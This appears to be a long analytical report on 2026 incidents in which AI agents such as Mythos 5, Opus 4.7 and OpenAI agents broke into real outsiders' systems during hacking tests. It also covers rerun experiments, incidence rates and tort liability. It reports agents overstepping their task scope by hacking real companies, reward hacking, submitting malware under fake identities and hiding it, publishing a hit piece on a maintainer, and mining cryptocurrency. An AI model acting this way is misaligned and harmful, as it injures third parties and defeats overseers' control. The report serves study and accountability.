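When Mythos 5 was about to decide to publish the package, its written reasoning mentioned in about 11% of the unedited reruns that the target might be real. Adding stronger signs that the target was real raised this to 88%. Yet the model went on acting outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. In one rerun, the model wrote that the site looked like either the real one or a very complete simulation, and said it was "proceeding regardless".

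Mythos 5 changed its behavior only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. With that statement added, it never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Opus 4.7 responded to different information. Anthropic gave it either more evidence that the company was real or evidence that it had no permission.

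| What Anthropic added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system | Reruns in which it went beyond reading data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A public record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The business record made little difference because the model already thought the company was real. The notice made a large difference, which suggests that the model attacked partly because it mistakenly believed it had permission. But it had taken little care over that belief. When Anthropic replayed key moments without added clues, only 1.5% of the reruns included reasoning that questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack.

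The research model had looked best in July because it stopped without any prompting, but the reruns made it look worse. When Anthropic restarted it from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of such runs would stop within about 120 actions. But the decisions may not be independent, and a model that has once reasoned its way into continuing may do so indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

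Anthropic changed the same model's instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty if it explained why. The model then quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When it had clear evidence that its surroundings were real but no such permission to quit, it did not attack, but it always began looking for another target that might be simulated. It apparently was not trying to attack real companies, but it pursued the task so persistently that it was likely to mistake another one for a legitimate target.

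Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that it should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. The other two models that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It may also explain some of the biased reasoning, since a model already committed to a plan interprets new evidence in light of it.

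### Inspecting the models' internal activity

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools to check activations for signs that a model's statements differed from what it represented internally. One turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language, which can contain invented details. The other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word, such as "probably", and produces only single words.

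Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the first tool flagged 44 (19%) as having an internal signal that the environment was real. The second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions where the model was describing a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

The first tool also described 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers from Mythos 5 (only 4%) as rationalisations. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for why its situation was simulated, so a tool that described it as "building a justification for continuing" may just have been describing the text. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive, and they would be weak evidence without the reruns.

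### Repeating the situation from the start

The reruns start partway through a run that has already gone wrong. To see how models behave from the beginning, Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if, for example, the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

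Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The rate was 22% for the older Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in April or later, and 12% for Sonnet 5, so the rates do not fall steadily from one generation to the next.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models would harm people in ordinary use, because another AI model simulated the outside world and was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Every model that did severe harm had also first said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 usually said this of the whole environment, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided that the people in it were bots or actors. The situation was in fact fake, so what looks like an excuse may sometimes have been a correct observation. Comparing the models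 with each other is more useful, although a model that is better at spotting simulations could score worse for that reason alone.

The older Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5 in one test, which simulated programming work with no connection to hacking. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. These results suggest that models can behave this way without being told to attack something.

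### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic had reason to call the incidents closer to an operational failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access and had asked them to attack something. Security exercises often include realistic details, so realistic details are not clear proof that a target is real. The company was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

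By the end of August, Anthropic had blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), but it had not yet settled whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were on the real internet. In September it withdrew its July judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

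The July view is right about what would have prevented the harm. A sealed test environment would almost certainly have protected all the victims, because the models in these four incidents did not have to break out of anything. Other failures in the set-up also mattered. The early Opus 4.6 could not leave its task, and the research model's target vanished partway through. The reruns suggest that a working exit or a clearly stated scope would have prevented some of the attacks even with internet access.

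That may explain how the models got into other people's systems, but it does not excuse what they did there. The excuse is strongest for the early Opus 4.6, which tried to quit eight times, though even that model could have stopped trying instead of entering somebody else's machine. It is much weaker for Opus 4.7, which knew that the company was real, and for Mythos 5, which kept going despite a day of evidence that it could have recognised as real.

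A further incident makes the operational explanation less convincing for Mythos 5. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published that October, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that the attempt did no real-world harm. Because the internet access was intentional in this test, an accidental connection cannot explain why Mythos 5 behaves this way.

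Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. They then tested how much that understanding would have mattered. During a long task, software replaces the older part of the record with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary just before the attack to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

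With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

These results look worse than Anthropic's, in which a single unambiguous line made Mythos 5 abandon its original route. The placement of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent result, while UK AISI put its edits in a summary alongside the model's existing plan. Placement could matter a lot, because Anthropic's reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. Neither group has tested this explanation directly.

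Järviniemi and colleagues also collected bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured a simulated maintainer. This pattern suggests bias more than ordinary error, though perhaps less strongly than it appears to, because the maintainer was in fact real and people need fewer bad arguments to support a true conclusion.

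Like Mythos 5, five other models, including Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three Anthropic models. The models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the model may have had nothing to rationalise because it had not considered the victim at all.

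### What OpenAI thinks drove its agents

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers meant. Its agents could have done this without believing they were in a simulation.

The company traces this habit to training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so each success makes another attempt more likely. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the models in the incident.

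Agents were more likely to join the message board and the attack the longer they worked and the harder their tasks were. Some of this relationship could reflect opportunity rather than persistence, since an agent that works longer has more time to come across a message board.

An experiment by Anthropic gives the reward-hacking explanation some independent support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that models could cheat on, then put it into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models, including Mythos 5, attacked at all. Learning to cheat on tasks can therefore make a model more likely to attack outsiders, at least in a simulation with deliberately easy targets. The result for Mythos 5 is puzzling given its 82% in the other exercise. In this simulation, however, Anthropic had told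 the models that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, which may have removed the reason to try.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. An intrusion on this scale may be rare, but the contributing factors are less so, since OpenAI says that it cannot easily ensure that every training problem has a legitimate solution, and one of its agents had used a stranger's Hugging Face login in May. However, the company reports that in preliminary experiments, giving its agents the instructions and software that its customers' agents use cut the rate at which they compromised outside infrastructure to less than 1% of what it had been. If that result holds up, the tendency is real but fairly easy to suppress in a product, and the danger is greatest when developers test a model without those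 protections.

### Evidence that an agent knew

An agent's statement that its surroundings are simulated is weak evidence that it did not know its actions were real. The agent also uses the reasoning behind that statement to justify its next step, and may distort the reasoning to do so. Such statements can also mislead safeguards. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed.

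A better test is whether the agent's conduct depends on the belief. If an agent goes ahead only because it thinks the target is simulated, doubting this should make it stop. Opus 4.7 passes a version of this test for belief in permission, so its error was probably sincere, though careless. Mythos 5 mostly fails the test for belief in simulation, because its conduct stayed the same when its doubts rose sharply. This does not prove that Mythos 5 knew it was harming anyone, since it could have sincerely believed in the simulation and also been willing to go ahead without that belief. The test shows only that its willingness to attack did not depend on the belief, which is still a bad sign for what it might do next time.

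Written admissions made before the act are stronger evidence than denials, because an agent looking for reasons to continue has little reason to invent them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made such admissions, since METR found that they had recognised the attack as unethical. Admissions made later, under questioning, deserve less weight. The UK experiment showed that a model can answer correctly about harm and then act as if the question had never come up, so the answer may reflect what the model can work out when asked rather than what it was considering when it acted.

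Hiding an action from people who would object is another sign of knowledge, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. That counts somewhat in the models' favour, although an agent that expects no human to be watching has no need to hide its actions. Whether any of this amounts to legal intent is a separate question.

Most of this evidence about the Claude models comes from the company that trained them. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to the transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce what they did. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it, but METR had not published a report on the four incidents by 23 November. It did publish a review of Anthropic's August risk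 report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on that report alone. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. Other researchers can currently check the Mythos 5 run, because Anthropic has released a lightly redacted transcript of it, but they have only Anthropic's description of the other six.

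## Comparing cases and estimating how often they happen

Most of the agents described so far broke into computers during hacking tests. Other documented cases involve different kinds of harm, and some happened outside tests. People notice some kinds of harm much more easily than others, which affects any estimate of how often agents harm outsiders.

### Trust

The best-documented case of an agent exploiting people's trust is the attack on an open-source project during the UK AI Security Institute's test. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. The institute had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took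 two.

In the worst run, the agent picked its victim by mistake. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent had seen a domain name in its test environment that a real developer also used for email. The agent concluded that the developer's project, myNetwork, would give it control of a target in the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project under an invented name and sent deceptive emails to two developers.

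Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer publicly. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir and used a second invented user to vouch for the first. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the second user's comment a few minutes after its own so that the two would look independent.

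Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code.

The attack did no known harm, but a suspicious user ran the agent's code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The attack might well have worked on someone less careful. It failed largely because a student who had no duty to check the code took an interest in it.

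Unlike the models in Anthropic's four incidents, this agent clearly tried to hide what it had done. That suggests it expected people to object, but it could still have thought they were characters in the exercise.

### Reputation

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down. jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the opening of Shambaugh's account, in which he explains that the project requires a human who can show they understand any new code.

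According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent then researched Shambaugh's background and published an article attacking his character. In it, the agent accused him of gatekeeping and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors." Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) adds that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the article.

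This was ordinary use, since somebody had apparently run the agent with OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, and let it contribute to public software. It is less certain that this agent acted alone than in the test cases, where investigators had records of the agents' instructions and reasoning. Shambaugh believes it was fully autonomous. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged" agent and points out that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had contained a lot of human activity posing as AI behaviour. If the operator asked for the article about Shambaugh, the case was misuse, though the harm to him was the same.

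It is also unclear whether the agent wrote the article to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code, which would make the attack on his reputation a means to its goal, or only to complain about the rejection, which would have done nothing for its task.

### Attention

AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents a shared goal and lets them work on the open internet. On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

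The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators, according to the experiment's own page, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). They carefully checked that each email had been sent, but paid much less attention to whether the recipients wanted it. One agent worked out how to find email addresses that developers had hidden. The only confirmed positive reply came from someone who runs a chair-caning business.

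On Christmas Day, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, received an email that Willison traced to the experiment. The developer Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also complained. The next day, the organisers banned the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first, and then from commenting on or contributing code to other people's projects. According to Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*, Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

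A Claude model wrote AI Digest's summary of that week, which carries a warning that it may contain errors, so the number of emails is approximate. The organisers' original instructions appear in full, and they show that Sage bears more responsibility than an operator whose agent contacts strangers unprompted. Sage had asked the agents to do things for a variety of people and get those people's confirmation, which was hard to do without taking up strangers' time. Each email took very little of its recipient's time, but one minute from each of 300 people would come to five hours.

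AI Village falls somewhere between a test and ordinary use. The organisers were studying the agents, but the agents had an everyday task and nobody had told them that the recipients were simulated.

### Computing power

The documented case of an agent taking computing power did not harm a third party in the same way. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of an agent model called ROME. A firewall flagged security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first treated it as an ordinary security incident, such as a setup error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred, at times when the agent was using tools and running code.

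The agent diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The processors belonged to Alibaba, the agent's developer, so Alibaba bore the cost. The agent also opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud, which could have given someone a way around the company's defences. If that computer belonged to an outsider, a third party may have been involved, but the paper reports only that the computer had an external address.

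None of the tasks specified or required mining. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect", but mining did not help complete the tasks, so it was a side effect and not an instrumental subgoal. The case is still relevant to third parties because an agent running on a customer's rented machines could also mine at the customer's expense.

### Data and access

Other developers have had incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems in tests.

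The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges further attacks by the company's agents on databases of widely used code, informational websites and "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". One of these government databases could be connected with the reported access to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the complaint's introduction does not name the governments, and the wording is too general to confirm that report.

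### One set of incidents, several rates

Estimating how common these cases are requires a denominator, which is the number of runs investigators checked for them. Anthropic has published several denominators for its own incidents, and they give very different rates.

Its July search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in every 23,500 runs. Adding the run with the early Opus 4.6, which this search missed, brings the total to seven runs.

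Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included training runs, logs from agents that had been working for other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same seven runs and no others of similar or worse severity. Dividing 481 million by seven gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million.

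| Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Runs or transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 481 million Anthropic transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| 7 | 9.2 million of those that showed signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 6 | 141,000 Anthropic hacking tests with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 10 | 122 UK AISI hacking tests | 1 in 12 |
| 9 | 43 of those tests, using Mythos 5 | 1 in 5 |

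The highest of Anthropic's three rates is about 2,900 times the lowest, although they describe almost the same harmful runs. The rates differ so much because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator between the two searches, and in most of those transcripts the agent probably had no way to reach an outsider. The difference is therefore not evidence that the models became 2,900 times safer.

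A risk estimate should use the number of runs in which the harm could have happened. If a developer ran another 141,000 hacking tests like those in Anthropic's first search, with the same models and the same accidental internet access, the rate from that search would predict about six harmful runs. The rate from the larger search would predict 0.002, which would suggest almost no risk. The larger search is useful for checking whether Anthropic had overlooked many serious cases elsewhere in its records.

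An estimate that covers several kinds of run should use a separate rate for each kind. The expected number of harmful runs is N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …, where N is the number of runs of one kind and p is the fraction of those runs that cause harm. One million runs without internet access may add almost nothing to the total, while a few dozen runs of a persistent model on a broken task could add several harmful runs.

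Investigators can narrow the denominator too far. If they count only the runs in which an agent decided to attack an outsider, the rate will be close to 100% and useless for planning. They should choose which runs to count using facts an operator can know before the run starts, such as whether the agent has internet access, whether the usual safeguards are on, and whether its instructions say which systems are off limits. Anthropic's seven harmful runs were all long, so a rate per hour would be fairer when comparing them with much shorter tasks.

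### How far the rates can be trusted

Six runs are not much to base a rate on, and four of them were repeats of the same test against the same company, so it is safer to count three separate incidents from the first search. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. Even this wide range accounts only for chance, not for missed cases or changes in the models.

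The UK rate of 1 in 12 is almost 2,000 times the rate from Anthropic's first search. Part of the difference arises because UK AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, while Anthropic reported unauthorised access to real systems. Mythos 5 also accounted for 35% of the UK runs, and it has done worse than most other Claude models in Anthropic's simulations. In some UK runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed.

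The UK runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's misconduct could therefore make misconduct more likely in later runs.

The five other models in the UK test took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined. This is only weak evidence that they rarely misbehave, because a model with a 7% chance of misbehaving in each run would still get through 44 runs without incident about 4% of the time. Each model had only about nine runs on average, too few to show that any one of them is safe.

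The number of harmful runs is also a poor measure of the amount of harm. One run of Mythos 5 put malicious software on 15 outside machines, while about 700 agents took part in the single attack on Hugging Face. That attack could be counted as one incident, as about 700 harmful runs, or by its number of victims. An insurer or regulator would probably want the expected loss, which depends on how much damage the harmful runs do as well as how often they happen. Nobody has published an estimate of the damage for these cases.

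### California's count of more than 80

The California complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as referring to "80 known incidents".

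Some of the 80 incidents involving OpenAI's agents may not have harmed outsiders. The complaint's introduction does not define loss of control, and it discusses an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure alongside attacks on other organisations. The total may therefore include incidents that damaged only OpenAI, or in which agents got onto the internet without permission but did nothing harmful there. However, one incident can have many victims, so the number of outsiders affected could be higher than 80.

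California says it cannot sort the incidents properly because OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about all of them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit as a whole. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the case appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards, its cooperation with the attorney general and the reports the company has published since July.

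Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, but that does not show whether OpenAI has them more or less often. Anthropic's four incidents are not comparable with OpenAI's 80, because Anthropic counted unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, while OpenAI's figure uses a California category that seems much broader. A comparison would need a common definition and the number of relevant runs at each company. Without those, a developer that searches thoroughly and reports everything can look worse than one that barely searches.

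### Cases that nobody counts

Developers hold most of the records, so they usually decide what to search for and what to publish. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed roughly a third of the incidents it had counted. The undisclosed ones may have been milder, but outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also set a threshold. It reported that its larger search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been less serious ones.

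Searches can also miss serious cases. Anthropic used an AI agent for its first search because there were too many transcripts to read by hand, and it discovered the gap in that search only while preparing records for METR. The larger search discarded about 98% of the transcripts in its first stage, so it would have missed any harmful run without the expected signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the remaining transcripts in the second stage and might have accepted a false claim that the target was simulated, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with the Mythos 5 transcript.

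Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two groups at different times and counting how many animals are in both. The same method can be applied to Anthropic's searches. The first search found three incidents, and the second found four, including the same three. The standard formula gives 4 × 3 ÷ 3, an estimate of four incidents in total, which looks encouraging because it suggests the second search missed none.

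But the formula assumes that the two searches were independent. Anthropic ran both, relied on AI to read transcripts each time, and already knew about all four incidents before the second search began. If both searches missed the same kinds of cases, the estimate would still be four however many they had missed. An outside group using different methods would provide a better check.

Victims cannot reliably fill the gap, because they may miss an intrusion, as the first two companies that Anthropic reached did. They are much more likely to notice an unwanted email or a public attack on their character, because the harm itself alerts them to the agent. This may help explain why the cases that occurred outside hacking tests involve harm to people's reputations or demands on their attention, while the known intrusions come mostly from tests in which somebody later examined the logs. The pattern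 does not show that agents in ordinary use rarely get into other people's accounts.

UK AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is some evidence that attacks as conspicuous as the one on myNetwork are uncommon in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that quiet misuse of a stranger's login is uncommon. Rates from hacking tests can't establish how often such incidents happen in ordinary use either, because developers remove safeguards for these tests that products normally have. Anthropic estimates that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the company's three main incidents.

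Public counts can also be too high, partly because unusual stories attract more coverage than routine ones. The matplotlib case would not belong in a count of autonomous harm if a person had ordered the article. Even if the agent acted alone, we can't estimate a rate for coding agents from one known case, because nobody has counted how many have had their work rejected and moved on.

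## Deciding who must compensate the victim

The stranger whose storage account OpenAI's agents used in July had no contract with OpenAI covering the test, so any claim for compensation would come under tort law, the part of civil law that covers wrongs between people who may never have dealt with each other. In the United States, judges in each state have made most of this law. The usual claim is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused a loss, and that the law compensates for losses of that kind. Even a victim who proves all this will be compensated only if the defendant can pay.

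Courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to agents. By the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

### What reasonable care costs

Duty is usually the easiest of these points to establish. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Negligence law protects people a risky activity might foreseeably injure, including those who never bought or used the model, and it binds operators as well as developers.

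A court decides whether a company breached the duty by asking what more the company should have done. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Under his test, a party is at fault for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the court compares B with the reduction in expected loss.

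Suppose a developer is planning a month of hacking tests, and an intrusion would cost outsiders $10 million. All the numbers here are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of an intrusion | Expected loss avoided | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the test network is sealed | $200,000 | Falls from 5% to 1% | $400,000 | Yes |
| Also have staff watch every run live | $3 million | Falls from 1% to 0.2% | $80,000 | No |

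A developer that checks the network but doesn't add the extra staff has taken reasonable care. Its tests still impose an expected loss of $100,000 on outsiders (a 1% chance of a $10 million loss), and under a negligence rule the outsiders bear that loss themselves.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the formula counts losses to strangers in full, even though they don't appear in the developer's own accounts. The result depends heavily on the estimate of P. If each harmful run cost outsiders $100,000 (again an invented figure), the expected losses from another 141,000 hacking tests would be $600,000 at the rate from Anthropic's first search and about $200 at the rate from its larger search. A $200,000 network check would seem compulsory at the first rate but far too expensive at the second. A court should use the first rate, because it comes from hacking tests alone.

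### What developers could foresee

P is the probability of harm as it would have looked beforehand to someone who knew what the defendant knew or should have known. This helps developers in the earliest cases. The early version of Opus 4.6 got into an outsider's machine in January 2026, before any of the year's disclosures, and Anthropic did not learn of it until August. OpenAI has a weaker defense for the July intrusion because some of its staff had seen warning signs in May and June.

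By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed intrusions. A developer that ran a hacking test on a connected machine after that could hardly claim that another intrusion was unforeseeable. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts expected foreseeability to become easier to argue as incidents became more frequent. The disclosures are less useful against a small firm whose bookkeeping agent uses a stranger's login, because nearly all the disclosures concerned tests with some safeguards switched off.

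A defendant may also admit that some harm was foreseeable but deny that anyone could have predicted the actual sequence. Mythos 5 searched for an email provider, published a package and gained access to a company that scans packages for malware, a sequence few people would have predicted. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that a novel or obscure route to the harm should not excuse the developer. That seems right for intrusions too. It should be enough that the developer could foresee malicious code from the test running on an outsider's computer.

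Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, goes further and questions whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents at all, because their behaviour is so unpredictable. Dropping the requirement would solve that problem, but a company can't weigh the cost of a precaution against a risk it had no way of knowing about. Negligence would in effect become strict liability, which is legal responsibility without proof of fault.

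Foreseeability also gives developers a reason not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks. Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts could give future plaintiffs evidence that they would not have against a developer that never searched. Courts can reduce the advantage of not searching by holding developers responsible for what they should have known, but the victim then has to prove what a proper search would have found.

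Victims may find it difficult to prove their claim when the developer holds most of the records. Ramakrishnan proposes that in some cases the model's behaviour should be enough to get the claim to a jury. If an agent did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a human, the victim would not also need expert evidence about how the developer trained or tested it. Courts already do something similar when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The proposal needs some care in hacking tests, where the agent's assigned task is to break into a computer. The malfunction would then be breaking into a computer that belonged to somebody else.

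### Blaming the agent

The victim must next show that the loss would not have happened without the breach. This looks fairly easy in Anthropic's four incidents, because a sealed test environment would almost certainly have protected everyone. It would be much harder for a company whose service key was among the dozens that agents took from Hugging Face. If somebody used the key six months later, the company would have to link the misuse to the July intrusion and rule out other leaks.

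Judges often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 appeals court decision, which held that a jury may infer that an act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. This reasoning might help a company whose key was stolen, though the company would still need some evidence that the July intrusion was the source.

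A defendant might also argue that the agent, not the company, caused the harm. This argument has some basis in older law, because another person's deliberate and unexpected act can break the chain of causation. Since 1 January 2026, however, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI, as given in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, would cover every agent in these cases, because it includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

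Under the section, the victim must still prove duty, breach, causation and loss, and the defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could not defend itself in a California court by saying that its agents chose to attack Hugging Face, but it could argue that a particular loss came from a login the victim had left in public, or that a reasonable developer would not have expected the attack.

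That last argument is close to the barred one, because much of what people mean when they say that an agent acted autonomously is that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Yet the section explicitly allows evidence about foreseeability. The law firm Baker Botts fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section should stop companies from presenting the agent as a separate culprit, but judges will have to decide when a foreseeability defence amounts to the same thing.

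### Losses that are only financial

Even a victim who proves all this may recover nothing, because negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss, meaning a loss of money that does not follow from an injury to the victim or damage to the victim's property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim of a lender who lost money by relying on accountants' careless audit of a company. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the people who had hired the ship could not recover for the time they lost, because they did not own the propeller.

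The rule is meant to stop a single mistake from leading to an almost unlimited bill, which is sensible. If agents knocked a platform like Hugging Face offline for a day, thousands of businesses might each lose a little money. But the rule also protects some defendants who seem to deserve no protection. Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose escaped parrot repeats things that sound like market tips. A passer-by who invests because of them has no claim against the trader. Under the standard rule, a careless developer whose agent defrauds someone is in the same legal position as the trader.

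The harms described in earlier sections would probably fare as follows.

| Loss | Prospects in an ordinary American negligence claim |
|---|---|
| The user account that Opus 4.7 deleted | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is property |
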